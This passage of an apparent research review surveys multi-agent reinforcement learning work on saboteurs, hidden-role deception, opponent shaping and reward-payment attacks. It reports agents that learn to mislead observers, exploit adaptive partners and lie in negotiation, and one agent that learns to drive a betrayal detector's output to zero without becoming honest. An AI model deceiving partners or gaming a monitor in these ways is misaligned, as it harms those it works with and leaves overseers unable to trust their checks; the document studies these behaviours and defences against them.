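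The calculation also assumes that players always choose the best option for their goals. Practical methods usually assume only that players are more likely to choose better options, so one odd choice doesn't decide the result. But if a bug makes a program withhold every time, these methods will still infer that it wants to do harm.

In *MDP-Based Analysis of Agent Interactions*, Ružejnikov and Guy (2025) suggest using estimated rewards to rule out malice. Two warehouse robots that block each other's way by accident, for example, don't intend any harm. The paper also classifies messages by whether they are truthful and what they are meant to achieve. A truthful message can still be meant to harm, as when a trading program announces that it will undercut its rivals. An agent may also feign hostility towards a secret ally to mislead a third party.

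Ružejnikov and Guy propose that deliberate help or harm is possible only if, in some situations, both agents' rewards depend on what happens. This seems too strong. Suppose two agents steer the same vehicle, and one earns rewards only in the north and the other only in the south. They have no rewarding situations in common, but each has a good reason to mislead the other about the route.

### Teams that may contain a saboteur

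In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) study teams of learning agents that share one reward. At the start of each game, every agent receives a type, 0 for cooperative or 1 for adversary. A hostile policy replaces an adversary's actions with ones that minimise the team's reward. The other agents see only part of the environment and don't know anyone else's type. Types stay fixed during a game, and at most one agent is an adversary.

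The cooperative agents try to maximise

sum over types of (probability of the type × team reward if that adversary does its worst)

Earlier methods in effect use the probabilities that hold before the game starts, which gives an ex ante solution. Li and colleagues instead look for an ex interim solution, in which each agent keeps updating the probabilities from what it has seen and chooses the best action for its current beliefs. In their solution, called an ex interim robust Markov perfect Bayesian equilibrium, agents update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, cooperative agents do their best given those beliefs, and the adversary does as much harm as it can. Li and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists if the game is finite, although agents may have to choose some actions at random.

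Their simplest test shows why updating helps. Two agents play 100 rounds, and in each round the state determines whether they should choose the same action or different ones. If each success is worth 1, two allies who coordinate can earn 100. An agent paired with a saboteur who anticipates its choices should act at random, which earns 50 on average whatever the saboteur does. An agent that can't tell the two cases apart has to do worse in one to do well in the other. But an agent that updates its beliefs can coordinate until the first failure and then act at random, which earns 100 with an ally and about 50 with a saboteur.

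The saboteur gains nothing by pretending to be an ally in this game, because every round it pretends gives the team a full point. In other games, pretending may let it do much greater harm later.

Li and colleagues also prove that the ex interim solution eventually does at least as well as the ex ante one against the worst adversary. The proof relies on beliefs converging to the truth, which requires types to behave differently enough to be told apart. A saboteur that cooperates until the last move of a finite game could do harm before the beliefs converge.

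To train the agents, Li and colleagues had to replace Bayes' rule with an approximation, since the rule requires knowing the other agents' policies. They use four kinds of neural network:

- The belief network estimates each agent's type from what an agent has observed. The researchers know the true types during training, so they can correct its mistakes.
- The cooperative policy chooses actions based on the observations and these beliefs.
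- The adversary's policy learns to minimise the team's reward.
- The critic estimates future reward, and both policies learn from its estimates.

Half of the training games have no adversary, and in the rest each agent is equally likely to be the adversary. The adversary's policy updates five or ten times for each update of the cooperative policy, so the cooperative agents always train against something close to the best attack. Li and colleagues prove that this kind of training converges to the equilibrium under certain conditions, including that a stable equilibrium exists.

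The other two tests were a foraging game with four agents and a battle in the computer game StarCraft II between four agents and three opponents. After training, the researchers froze the cooperative agents and trained a new adversary to exploit them, repeating this for each position in the team and five random seeds. In all three games, the team's reward under attack was close to the highest possible and matched the reward of an ideal version that knew the true types. Without an adversary, the agents cooperated about as well as ordinary ones.

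An otherwise identical version without beliefs did worse, which suggests that the beliefs account for much of the gain. In one StarCraft battle, its saboteur moved forward as if to help two wounded allies, who then retreated and left a weaker ally exposed to enemy fire. Agents trained with another standard method followed the saboteur away from the battle and left one team member to face three opponents.

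Li and colleagues also tested random actions, noisy observations and adversaries trained against other methods. Averaged over all disturbances, their method beat the baselines by about 6% in the matching and foraging games and 25% in StarCraft. It was robust to noisy observations although it was never trained on them, whereas a method designed for such noise failed against hostile actions.

This is good evidence that inference can withstand an attacker that has studied the defenders. However, the team never faced more than one saboteur, as in training. The experiments don't cover two saboteurs, who could vouch for each other or take turns attacking.

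Agents can learn something about others' intentions even without a belief network. In *Do Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Model Intentions?* (2022), three agents had to spread out over three landmarks. The researchers used a linear formula to predict each agent's final landmark from the activity inside another agent's network. Accuracy rose from about 55% early in the game to 80% near the end, compared with 33% for guessing.

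This knowledge depended on familiar partners. Each agent had developed a favourite landmark during training, and its performance dropped sharply when unfamiliar partners left only its least favourite landmark available. Presenting the other agents in random order during training reduced the problem.

### Games with hidden roles

Party games such as Werewolf and Among Us require players to find a traitor in their group. In *Hidden Agenda*, Kopparapu, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2022) built a similar game for learning agents. Four crewmates collect fuel for their ship, while an impostor tries to freeze them with a short-range beam. Only the impostor knows everyone's role. From time to time, or when a crewmate sees someone being frozen, all players move to a voting room. For 25 steps, they can see one another's votes and change their own. Any player with at least half of the final votes goes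 to jail. The crew wins by collecting enough fuel or jailing the impostor, and the impostor wins when only one crewmate is left.

The researchers trained two kinds of agent, ten times each, for a billion steps. With standard agents, the impostor came to dominate in all ten runs, mostly by freezing crewmates. The other kind was also trained to predict each player's role. With these agents, the crew came to win mainly by voting in three runs and by collecting fuel in two, and the impostor dominated the other five. In the runs the crew dominated, its role predictions improved early in training. By the end, the predictions were about equally good in all the runs, presumably because the impostors had become harder to identify. An early advantage in inferring roles may therefore decide the outcome, because it leaves the other side too few wins to learn from.

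Some crewmates worked in pairs and tended to vote for the same player as their partner, although the game has no spoken or written communication. In one game, the impostor stayed close to the pink crewmate, fired at it and missed. The others seemed unsure which of the two had fired, and they mistakenly jailed the pink crewmate. The impostor then fired at the green crewmate and missed. The green crewmate voted against the impostor for almost all of the next round, and the group jailed the impostor. The first vote had helped the impostor, which needs only three of the four crewmates out of the game to win.

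This account is the researchers' own interpretation of a single game, so it shows that false accusations happen but not how often. The agents also had the same four partners in the same roles throughout training, so the crew may have learned to recognise one impostor's habits, as the agents in the landmark experiment adapted to one another. Kopparapu and colleagues chose the game's settings to produce a wide variety of strategies, so the number of runs each side won is weak evidence about other settings.

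In *Learning to Deceive in Multi-Agent Hidden Role Games*, Aitchison, Benke and Sweetser (2022) rewarded agents directly for misleading others. Their game, Rescue the General, has four blue soldiers, one red and one green. The blue soldiers know where a general is and must drag him to the edge of the map, which takes at least two of them. The red soldier must find and shoot the general, and the green one earns points by cutting wood. Only the red soldier can see the roles of the players around it.

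Before acting, the red soldier estimates how an observer would interpret the action. The model compares two probabilities:

ρ = (chance of the action for a red soldier) / (average chance over all roles, weighted by the observer's beliefs)

If ρ is above 1, the action makes the observer more confident that the soldier is red. The soldier receives a bonus of −log ρ, so it gains from actions that suggest it has another role.

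Suppose an observer thinks a soldier is red with probability 20%, green with 20% and blue with 60%. A red soldier would shoot in a certain direction 50% of the time, and a green or blue soldier 5% of the time. If the soldier shoots, ρ is 3.6, the observer's belief in red rises to 71%, and the soldier loses 1.27. If the soldier instead walks to a tree, which a red soldier would do 10% of the time, a green one 60% and a blue one 5%, ρ is 0.59, the belief in red falls to 12%, and the soldier gains 0.53.

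The soldier has to consider what the observer can see. A blue soldier that doesn't know the general is standing there may not interpret the shot as a sign that the shooter is red.

At the end of training, blue soldiers facing a deceptive opponent gave the other players' true roles an average probability of 0.617, compared with 0.707 for those facing an opponent without the bonus. Using only the number of players in each role would have given 0.659. The deceived soldiers may have done worse than if they had observed nothing, but this is uncertain because the margins of error are 0.07 to 0.08.

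The red soldier gained little from deception. Its average score rose from −8.71 to −7.21, where a loss counts as −10 and a win as 10. Blue teams took longer to learn a winning strategy against it but ended up equally successful. A deceiver can confuse others about its role and still fail to reach its goal, especially if the bonus encourages harmless actions.

Without the bonus, the red soldier did not learn to deceive, but the green soldier did, even though it received no reward for deception. Aitchison and colleagues suspect that the red soldier had begun to imitate the green one, so the green soldier had to stop looking green to avoid being shot. Hiding one's role is weak evidence of malice, because innocent agents also have reason to do it when others might mistake them for an enemy.

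### Deceivers that learn to avoid detection

In Pittaras's *A Cooperative Reinforcement Learning Environment for Detecting and Penalizing Betrayal* (2022), false messages can result from either self-interest or error. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each live in a small world with food that only the other can see, so they have to tell each other where it is. Food that Bob fails to find may later appear in Alice's world, which gives her a reason to mislead him. But hunger distorts an agent's messages, so if Alice starves Bob, she can no longer rely on his directions. A false message from Bob may therefore be an error caused by hunger rather than an attempt to mislead her.

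Bob always tried to be truthful, while Alice learned from reward. She soon began sending him to empty places and earned more than he did. She was selfish rather than malicious, because she gained food by misleading him.

Pittaras then trained a neural network to recognise betrayal from 33 measurements, including hunger, rewards and messages. It scored 68% on a measure that combines missed betrayals and false alarms, compared with 49% for a chance baseline. However, when Pittaras used the detector's output to penalise Alice during training, she appeared to learn to lower that output almost to zero without becoming honest, so the detector's accuracy on her earlier behaviour did not predict its accuracy once she was penalised.

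A penalty based on the detector rewards any behaviour that the detector misses. One partial remedy is to keep retraining the detector on new behaviour, much as Li and colleagues' belief network keeps learning alongside its adversary. Another is to leave a second detector out of the agent's training, so that the agent can't learn to avoid it.

Even a perfect record of an attacker's behaviour may not reveal what it could do. In *Online Security Learning in Cooperative Multi-Agent Systems under Hidden Byzantine Attacks*, Sun and Wang (2026) consider a team whose compromised members see the planned actions and can secretly replace their own. The team sees its plans and the results, but not the actions its members took.

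Suppose a delivery team takes either the north or the south road each day. One compromised member could wreck every delivery on one of the roads but never does. Every delivery succeeds, so the team can't learn which road is dangerous, even if it knows who that member is. Whether the dangerous road is the north or the south one, the results look the same, so any method of choosing takes the dangerous road at least half the time in at least one of these two cases. Sun and Wang use a similar construction to prove that no learning method can guarantee security from observed results alone.

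Their own method doesn't try to identify anyone. It looks for plans that do well whatever the compromised members do, and Sun and Wang split its shortfall in security into two parts:

shortfall in security = shortfall in actual results + gap between the actual attack and the worst possible one

Over K rounds, the expected shortfall in actual results grows roughly as the square root of K, so the average shortfall per round approaches zero. The second part can't be reduced by learning, because it depends on attacks that haven't happened. The team therefore learns how to defend itself when an attacker always does its worst, but remains unprepared for stronger attacks if it has faced only mild ones. The method also relies on a difficult planning step, and Sun and Wang don't show how to carry it out efficiently.

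An attacker may also change how common each type is. In *Beyond Bayesian Nash*, Aggarwal and How (2026) study a version of capture-the-flag in which one team doesn't know where the other has hidden its flag. If the searching team can check only one side and believes there is a 60% chance that the flag is on the right, its best choice is always to search on the right. An opponent that knows this will hide the flag on the left every time and never lose it. If the searching team tosses a coin to choose a side instead, it will find the flag half of the time, wherever the opponent hides it.

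Aggarwal and How propose minimising the largest regret, where regret is the difference between what a team achieves and what it could have achieved had it known the type. To avoid too much caution, they assume that types that are rare under the prior remain rare, but let the other probabilities shift freely. In their experiments, this gave considerably better worst-case results than strategies that relied on the prior.

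The assumption about rare types may suit hiding places, some of which are hard to reach. It suits social media less well, because an operator who can easily create accounts can make malicious ones common.

### When the inference is wrong

Watching an agent for longer can't distinguish between two objectives that lead to the same behaviour. Suppose that 5% of accounts are malicious and 10% post for money, and that both kinds post falsehoods with probability 0.6. After three false posts in a row, the probability is 32% that an account is malicious, 65% that it is paid and 3% that it is neither. More false posts will make honest error even less likely, but malice will remain half as likely as payment.

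Changing the incentives can help distinguish malicious accounts from paid ones. Suppose the platform stops all payments, and paid accounts then become as accurate as ordinary ones. If the account posts three more falsehoods, the probability that it is malicious rises to 99%. A malicious account could pass as a paid one by posting accurately after the payments stop, but it would have to give up the harm it wanted to do.

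The prior matters most when there is little evidence. With the original figures, one false post raises the probability of malice from 1% to 6%, or from 20% to 60%. Six false posts raise it above 99% in both cases. Evidence corrects a bad prior quickly for blunt bots and slowly for careful ones, but it can never correct a prior of zero.

A list of types also acts as a prior, because it gives zero probability to any type left out. *Large Language Model Orchestration under Heterogeneous Preferences via Explicit Persona Inference* (2026), for example, describes a system that updates its beliefs over a fixed library of personas. An agent that matches none of the listed types will still be classified as one of them. Suppose the list contains only blunt bots and ordinary accounts, and an account posts 30 falsehoods in 100 posts. Bayes' rule gives a 99.7% probability that the account is ordinary,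 even though fewer than one in ten million ordinary accounts would post that many falsehoods.

The platform should therefore also check whether the most likely type explains the behaviour well. *ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) similarly proposes anomaly detection as a defence against deception. However, an anomaly shows only that the list of types is incomplete, and an honest agent with unusual habits will trigger the same alarm.

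Honest agents can also look malicious if their errors aren't independent. Someone who believes one false story may post it in three versions. Counting these as separate pieces of evidence gives a 92% probability of malice, but if all three come from one mistake, the correct figure is closer to 24%.

In a social dilemma, an agent that wrongly judges its partner to be malicious can provoke behavior that seems to confirm the judgment. Suppose two honest agents each defect by accident in 10% of rounds, believe that malicious agents defect in 60%, and stop cooperating once they think the probability that their partner is malicious exceeds 90%. If one defects by accident three times in a row, the other's estimate reaches 92% and it stops cooperating. After three of these defections, the first agent reaches the same conclusion about its partner and stops cooperating too. Each then sees only defections,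 so neither has a reason to change its mind.

The agents wrongly assume that an honest partner would still defect only 10% of the time. An honest partner that suspects them would defect in nearly every round, so its refusal to cooperate is weak evidence of its objective. Agents that take this into account, or that occasionally offer to cooperate again, can recover. The results of Li and colleagues also suggest that suspicion need not destroy cooperation, since their agents worked together well when there was no saboteur. Half of the agents' training games had no saboteur, so they had practised trusting each other as well as defending themselves.

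How certain a platform needs to be before acting against an account depends on how much damage a mistake would do. If excluding an honest account does ten times as much damage as leaving a bot in place, exclusion makes sense only when the probability of malice is above 91%. If briefly delaying an honest account's posts does only a quarter of the damage that delaying a bot's posts prevents, a probability of 20% is enough. The platform would therefore delay the posts of the careful bot with three false posts, whose probability of malice is 30%, but would not exclude it.

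## Predicting how other agents will respond

To choose the right action, an agent needs to predict what will follow from it, as well as how likely its partner is to be malicious. For example, when two agents share a patch of apples that grow back only if some are left, each has to predict whether leaving the last apple will lead to more, whether the other agent will eat it, and what the other agent will learn. An agent whose partner fires a beam at it whenever it approaches the last apple may learn to stay away or to fire first.

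### World models in a social dilemma

A world model can predict both the environment and other agents' next moves. It is a neural network that compresses an agent's observations into a short internal state and learns how that state changes after each action. *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agent can then plan without trying everything in the real environment.

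Ríos, Quijano and Giraldo (2023), in *Understanding the World to Solve Social Dilemmas using Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tested world models on two agents with a single apple patch. Apples were scarcer and grew back more slowly than in earlier studies, and either agent could temporarily remove the other with a beam. They trained some pairs with DreamerV2, which learns a world model, and others with two standard methods that do not.

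The standard learners kept eating every apple in the patch. The agents with world models learned to wait beside the last apple until others had grown back, and they ate more on average. When the researchers ran the learned models forward, the predicted number of apples depended on how many were left at the start. In these predictions, the other agent appeared as a blur over several squares, which suggests that the model represented uncertainty about where it would go. The models also predicted attacks on the other agent.

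This is only modest evidence that prediction leads to cooperation. The researchers measured average consumption, which doesn't show how the agents divided the apples, and an agent that keeps removing its rival can preserve the patch even if the rival shows no restraint. DreamerV2 also practises in its own simulation, so it may simply have learned more from the 2,000 episodes that every method received.

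An agent's world model learns from past behaviour. If another agent has left the last apple alone a hundred times, the model will predict that it will do so again. This prediction fails if the other agent was waiting for the right moment to take the apple, or if it is still learning, partly from what the first agent does to it.

### Learning with the other learner in mind

Opponent shaping tries to predict and influence what others will learn. Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known method, called LOLA after the paper's title. Agent 1's policy depends on a list of adjustable numbers, θ1, and agent 2's on another list, θ2. Their expected total rewards, V1 and V2, depend on both lists. An ordinary learner treats the other's policy as fixed and takes a small step in the direction that raises its own reward fastest. For agent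 2, this step is

change in θ2 = η × ∇₂V2

where η is the learning rate and the gradient ∇₂V2 lists how much V2 would rise for a small increase in each number in θ2. A LOLA agent maximises the reward it will get after its opponent has taken that step:

V1(θ1, θ2 + η∇₂V2)

For small steps, this is approximately

V1(θ1, θ2) + η × (∇₂V2 · ∇₂V1)

The dot means that one multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the results. The added term is positive if the change that agent 2 will make for its own benefit also benefits agent 1. Since ∇₂V2 depends on θ1, agent 1 can influence which way agent 2 will move. LOLA therefore changes θ1 in the direction

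∇₁V1 + η × (∇₂V1 · ∇₁∇₂V2)

where ∇₁∇₂V2 measures how agent 1's policy affects the direction of agent 2's learning. To keep the focus on that influence, the rule ignores the fact that ∇₂V1 also depends on θ1.

For example, suppose a player who cooperates loses 1 and gives the other player 3. Agent 2 cooperates with probability y. Agent 1 returns each act of cooperation with probability r in the next round, and otherwise defects. Per round, V1 is (3 − r)y and V2 is (3r − 1)y, so agent 2 learns to cooperate more only if r is above one third. If r is 0.25 and y is 0.2, an ordinary learner in agent 1's place would lower r, because returning cooperation lowers its immediate payoff (its gradient is −0.2). With η = 0.1, LOLA adds 0.1 × 2.75 × 3, or about 0.83, to this gradient, so it raises r instead. Once r passes one third, agent 2 starts to cooperate more.

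Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA on a repeated prisoner's dilemma with the usual sentences of zero to three years. Two ordinary learners each served an average of 1.99 years per round, close to the two years they would serve if both always defected. When one player switched to LOLA, it served 1.28 years and its partner 1.54. When both used LOLA, they served 1.04 years each, mostly by playing tit-for-tat. A player that went a step further and predicted how a LOLA opponent would learn served 1.17 years against that opponent.

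These results rely on exact knowledge of the opponent's policy and payoffs. In a harder game, two agents collect coins. Each agent has its own colour and loses two points whenever the other takes a coin of that colour. LOLA agents that knew each other's policies took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time. When they had to estimate the policies from behaviour, the share fell to about 60%.

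### Opponents that are hostile or don't learn

An opponent that wants nothing except agent 1's loss has V2 = −V1. Its gradient is then the exact opposite of agent 1's, and LOLA's objective becomes

V1 − η × |∇₂V1|²

The second term penalizes leverage, which is how much the opponent can change agent 1's reward by adjusting its own policy. LOLA's rule follows only half the gradient of this penalty because of the dependence it ignores, but it still pushes agent 1 towards policies that are hard to exploit.

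In matching pennies, a simple case, two players each show heads or tails, and agent 1 wins 1 if they match and loses 1 if they don't. Suppose agent 1 shows heads 80% of the time and its opponent 50%. Agent 1 breaks even on average at first, but with a learning rate of η = 0.1, the opponent's next learning step lowers its own share of heads to 38%, and agent 1 then loses an average of 0.144 per game. If agent 1 shows heads half of the time, the opponent can't gain by changing its own share. Pairs of LOLA agents reliably learned to play this way, whereas ordinary learners kept adjusting to each other's habits.

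A LOLA agent gets this protection only if it knows or infers that its opponent is hostile. If it assumes the opponent is an ordinary selfish agent, it will expect the opponent to learn to cooperate in response to its favours.

LOLA also makes mistakes against opponents that don't learn, because it models them as learners. Suppose a program shows heads 60% of the time and never adapts. The best reply is to show heads every time, which earns 0.2 per game on average. A LOLA agent that models the program as learning with η = 0.1 stops at 75% heads and earns only 0.1. In a social dilemma, such an agent may keep rewarding or punishing a bot whose behaviour is fixed.

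The prediction can also fail when the opponent is shaping too. *COLA* (2022) points out that LOLA's assumption is then inconsistent, because each agent expects to influence the other without having to adapt in return. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games*, by Letcher, Foerster and colleagues, calls this behaviour "arrogant".

### Shaping as exploitation

An agent can use its influence over a learner to cooperate with the learner or exploit it. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games*, trained a neural network to discover its own learning rule, called DUOS. During play, DUOS sees only its own payoffs and both players' moves. Training rewarded DUOS for its total return over many matches against copies of itself, ordinary learners and fixed strategies.

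In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, an ordinary learner ended up cooperating in 92.9% of rounds with DUOS, which cooperated in only 16.4%. When the learner faced DUOS's final strategy from the start, it cooperated in only 14.1% of rounds. The learner's high cooperation therefore depended on DUOS changing its strategy along the way. Two copies of DUOS, however, cooperated with each other in 99.8% of their final rounds.

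DUOS maximizes its own payoff, but the method doesn't require this, so an attacker could presumably train a shaper to lower its victim's payoff instead. Lee and colleagues prepared DUOS for opponents trained specifically to beat it. In matching pennies, where DUOS loses whenever its opponent gains, this reduced a measure of its exploitability from 0.376 to 0.144.

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) found that cooperation can arise because learners can be exploited. Their agents played 100-round prisoner's dilemmas, half against other learners and half against opponents with random fixed strategies, without being told which. To do well, they had to work out their opponent's strategy during the game and adapt to it. A new agent could then learn to extort an adaptive agent, making it cooperate on unfair terms. But when two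 extortionists met, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents that trained only with other learners, or knew whom they were facing, ended up defecting.

Mutual pressure leads to cooperation because each agent wants the other to cooperate. A malicious agent wants the other to lose, so this pressure wouldn't make it cooperate, and it could still exploit its partner's adaptability.

A deceiver might prefer to influence opponents' beliefs. *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping* (2026) applies shaping to these beliefs, but in games with hidden roles its results depended heavily on technical details such as the quality of the agent's value estimates.

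### Whether to risk the first cooperation

An agent that can't change its partner's strategy can still weight the partner's possible responses by their probabilities. For example, a repeated prisoner's dilemma might give 5 to a lone defector, 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection and 0 to a lone cooperator. After each round, there is a 90% chance of another. There is a probability p that the partner defects in every round, and otherwise it plays tit-for-tat.

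If the agent cooperates first and then copies its partner, it expects 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 with a tit-for-tat player. With a constant defector, it gets 0 and then 1 per round, for a total of 9. If it always defects, it expects 5 + 9 = 14 with the tit-for-tat player and 10 with the defector. Cooperating first is therefore better if

30(1 − p) + 9p > 14(1 − p) + 10p

which holds if p is below 16/17, or 94%. The agent should cooperate even with a partner that is very probably a defector, because it risks 1 to gain 16.

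A malicious partner may be able to do more harm than it would by defecting alone. Suppose it can use the agent's first cooperation to inflict an extra loss of 50, for example by misusing a password the agent has shared. The 9 becomes −41, and the limit on p falls to 16/67, or 24%. For an extra loss of L, the limit is 16/(17 + L). If the agent can reduce the extra loss from 50 to 5 by sharing less at first, the limit rises to 73%. Reducing the possible loss may be easier than finding out more about the partner.

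The agent could also defect once, watch what the partner does, and start cooperating only if the partner cooperated.

| Agent's strategy | Partner plays tit-for-tat | Partner always defects | Partner always defects and can inflict 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate first, then copy | 30 | 9 | −41 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 10 |
| Defect once and watch | 29.3 | 10 | 10 |

The agent loses only 0.7 by watching when its partner is a tit-for-tat player, which retaliates once and then forgives. When 50 is at stake, watching is better than cooperating first if p is above about 1.4%. But a malicious partner that expects this test can cooperate in the first round and strike in the second. The agent then ends up with −31.9, and watching is better than constant defection only if p is below 25%, about the same limit as before.

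### Language models that reciprocate

Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, trained language models to cooperate without being easy to exploit. They used three games: a repeated prisoner's dilemma with neutral labels, a game in which two players divide hats, books and balls, and Trust-and-Split, in which players divide ten coins. In each round of Trust-and-Split, the players receive different rock-paper-scissors hands, and each coin is worth 10 to the player with the winning hand and 1 to the other. Each player sees only its own hand, sends one message and then proposes how many coins to take. If the proposals add up to more than ten, the players share the coins in proportion to their proposals.

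If both players are honest and the winning hand takes all ten coins, each player averages 50 per round. If both always demand all ten, each gets five, worth 50 to one player and 5 to the other, an average of 27.5. Ordinary reinforcement learning made models from several families play greedily in all three games, although some had started out more cooperative.

The alternative, Advantage Alignment, is a form of opponent shaping that is cheap enough for large models. An action's advantage for a player is how much better things turned out for that player than expected. Leaving aside some discounting, the method reinforces an action according to

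own advantage + β × partner's advantage × sum of own earlier advantages

where β sets the strength of the second term. If things have gone well for the agent, the second term favours actions that help its partner. If they have gone badly, it favours actions that hurt the partner. The result resembles tit-for-tat, though nobody programmed that strategy into the model.

The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, eight times with different random seeds. In Trust-and-Split, they compared it with greedy models that had learned from their own reward and cooperative ones that had learned from the total reward:

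| Pair | Average for the first | Average for the second |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Cooperative and cooperative | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Cooperative and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Advantage Alignment with itself | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Advantage Alignment and cooperative | 44.9 | 37.1 |

Against a greedy partner, the Advantage Alignment model earned 1.3 less than a greedy model would have, while a cooperative model earned 10 less. The Advantage Alignment model also somewhat exploited partners that always cooperated.

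In a harder test, a new model trained specifically against a fixed opponent. Against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to reason only briefly, the new model learned to take more and more of the coins. It sometimes claimed that scissors beat rock, and the larger model accepted this. Against a fixed Advantage Alignment model, the new model found no better strategy than cooperating.

All these opponents wanted coins. In this game, demanding all ten is also the most harmful proposal, so the results give some idea of how the model would handle an openly malicious opponent. They are less informative about a malicious partner that stays honest until a round in which betrayal does the most damage. Training is also unreliable. Two of the eight runs ended in greedy play, and all three attempts with another model family, Olmo, broke down. During training, the method needs to know the other player's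 advantages, which an adversary is unlikely to provide.

### Predicting a partner from one's own point of view

Reciprocal Q-Augmentation, the method by Morri and colleagues that switches between a cooperative and a hostile policy, values the partner's predicted response as if the agent were in the partner's place:

adjusted value = Q(own action, partner's action) + α × Q(partner's predicted response, own action)

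The second Q is the agent's own value function with the roles swapped. The cooperative policy adds this term, and the hostile policy subtracts it. Suppose the partner always defects in a prisoner's dilemma with payoffs 4, 3, 1 and 0, and α is 1. Over a single round, cooperation is worth 0 + 4 = 4 under the cooperative policy and defection is worth 1 + 1 = 2, so the agent keeps cooperating with a defector. An agent with only this policy averaged 0.7 per round against PPO, a standard learning method, which averaged 3.7.

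The full method therefore keeps a running total of how far the partner's actions fall short of what a cooperative partner would have provided. When the total passes a threshold, the agent becomes hostile for a fixed number of steps, then returns to cooperation. With this switch, the combined reward in the prisoner's dilemma rose to 5.99 out of 6, compared with 2 for two PPO learners. In Stag Hunt, it rose from 4 to 7.98 out of 8.

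The improvement was smaller in the Traveler's Dilemma, where each player names a number from 2 to 10 and the player with the lower number wins a bonus. The combined reward rose from 14 to 16.8 out of 20 when the agent learned during play, and to 19.3 when it had trained beforehand.

The switch helped less in CleanUp-Lite, where somebody has to clean a river for no reward so that apples can grow. Two PPO learners together earned 14 on average. Pairing PPO with the switching agent raised this to 16, and with the always cooperative agent to 18, but results varied so much between the five runs that these differences are uncertain. The switching agent also tried to zap its partner far more often than two cooperative agents did. Such retaliation hurts the shared goal because a punished partner can't clean while it is out of the game.

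Swapping roles works when the partner ranks outcomes in the same order as the agent, even if the sizes of its payoffs differ. A malicious partner ranks them differently, so it would welcome the hostile phases and could exploit the agent each time cooperation resumed. Suppose the agent repeatedly cooperates for two rounds and is then hostile for eight, while the partner always defects. The agent averages 0.8 per round, but would average 1 if it never cooperated.

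### Agents that pay each other

Agents can also influence what others learn by giving them rewards. Each agent learns from its reward from the environment plus any rewards it receives from others. In the game Escape Room, a door opens only if an agent pulls a lever. Pulling the lever reduces that agent's reward by 1, while leaving through the door gives a reward of 10. Both agents benefit if the one at the door gives the other more than 1 but less than 10 for pulling the lever.

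In *Deception in Social Learning: A Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Perspective*, Chelărescu (2021) warned that such payments give agents direct access to one another's learning. In Harvest, a game about a shared apple orchard, an agent with unlimited funds could pay the others not to explore and keep most of the apples for itself. Chelărescu presented this as a possibility, not an experimental result.

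Chelărescu then demonstrated a related problem in a thesis, *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Chelărescu counts an agent as exploited if its total reward, after transfers between agents, is lower than it would have been if both agents had learned independently. In a version of Escape Room where the reward for reaching the door is only 1.1, independent learners stay put and get 0. When the agents could transfer reward to each other, one learned to pull the lever. The other then stopped transferring reward, but the first kept pulling the lever at a loss.

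The payer in this experiment was selfish. Payments cost it something, and it learned that it could stop paying once its partner had formed the habit. A malicious payer could use the same method to teach a habit that benefits nobody.

The agent that pays can also end up worse off. In Cleanup, a larger version of the river game, the agent that cleaned earned 100 and the one that paid it lost 60, although each would have earned about 5 by learning independently. Their combined earnings were still higher with payments.

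### Payments as an attack

*PIMbot* (Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues, 2023) studied deliberate abuse in simulations of robots playing Escape Room. One robot sent the others a constant reward of 50, far more than the 10 available at the door. The others sometimes succeeded during roughly the first 1,800 episodes, while they were still exploring, but their success rate then collapsed.

Nikkhoo and colleagues explain that the robots' policies stop changing because the extra reward dominates their total reward. Robots learn from noisy samples, so a penalty of 1 is hard to detect beside an extra reward of 50, even though in theory an extra reward that doesn't depend on a robot's actions shouldn't affect which action looks best. Leaving through the door also ends the episode, so a robot that receives 50 at every step has a reason never to leave.

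The robot could also do harm without rewarding other robots, by refusing to act or trying to minimise its own reward. The damage depended on whether the team had a spare member. When the team had four robots and the door needed three at the lever, every robot was essential, and the success rate fell to zero. When the door needed only two at the lever, the other three robots learned to finish the task without the saboteur.

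The team learned the task sooner when one robot was selfish and ignored the others' payments, because that robot headed for the door regardless of what they offered. With four robots, learning took 10,500 episodes instead of 14,000.

### What protects learners, and what it costs

The simplest defence is to let agents refuse payments. In Chelărescu's thesis, this option prevented exploitation but also ended cooperation, leaving both agents with 0. The test was demanding because, with a door worth 1.1 and a lever that costs 1, only payments between 1 and 1.1 benefit both agents. With a door worth 10, that range would be much wider, so refusal might harm cooperation less. Chelărescu's review suggests refusing payments based on the payer's reputation, which would avoid turning away honest payers but requires a reliable way to score them.

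Learners could also subtract the average payment before updating their policies. This would remove much of the effect of a constant payment of 50, but an attacker could respond by paying only robots that stand still. Capping payments at 10 would prevent oversized ones, but a malicious payer could still outbid an honest one that offers 2.

Requiring agents to fund payments from their own earnings would limit an attacker further, since a robot that earns at most 10 can't keep paying out 50. But it would also stop an honest agent with no savings from paying for work that will benefit it only later.

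Agents could instead agree on the size of payments. In *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter et al., 2024), they do this by decentralised consensus, so the amount doesn't have to be fixed in advance. In *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026), agents exchange the differences between their rewards, so that payments adjust when the environment's rewards change. Both methods depend on what agents tell one another, so a malicious agent could lie about its rewards or try to distort the consensus.

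Nikkhoo and colleagues suggest that robots keep exploring to some extent, whatever payments they receive. This gives them a chance to rediscover the door, but they also continue to make mistakes after learning the task. Another suggestion is a central unit that manages policies and payments. It could block a payment of 50, but everyone would have to trust it, and an attacker who took it over would control all the payments.

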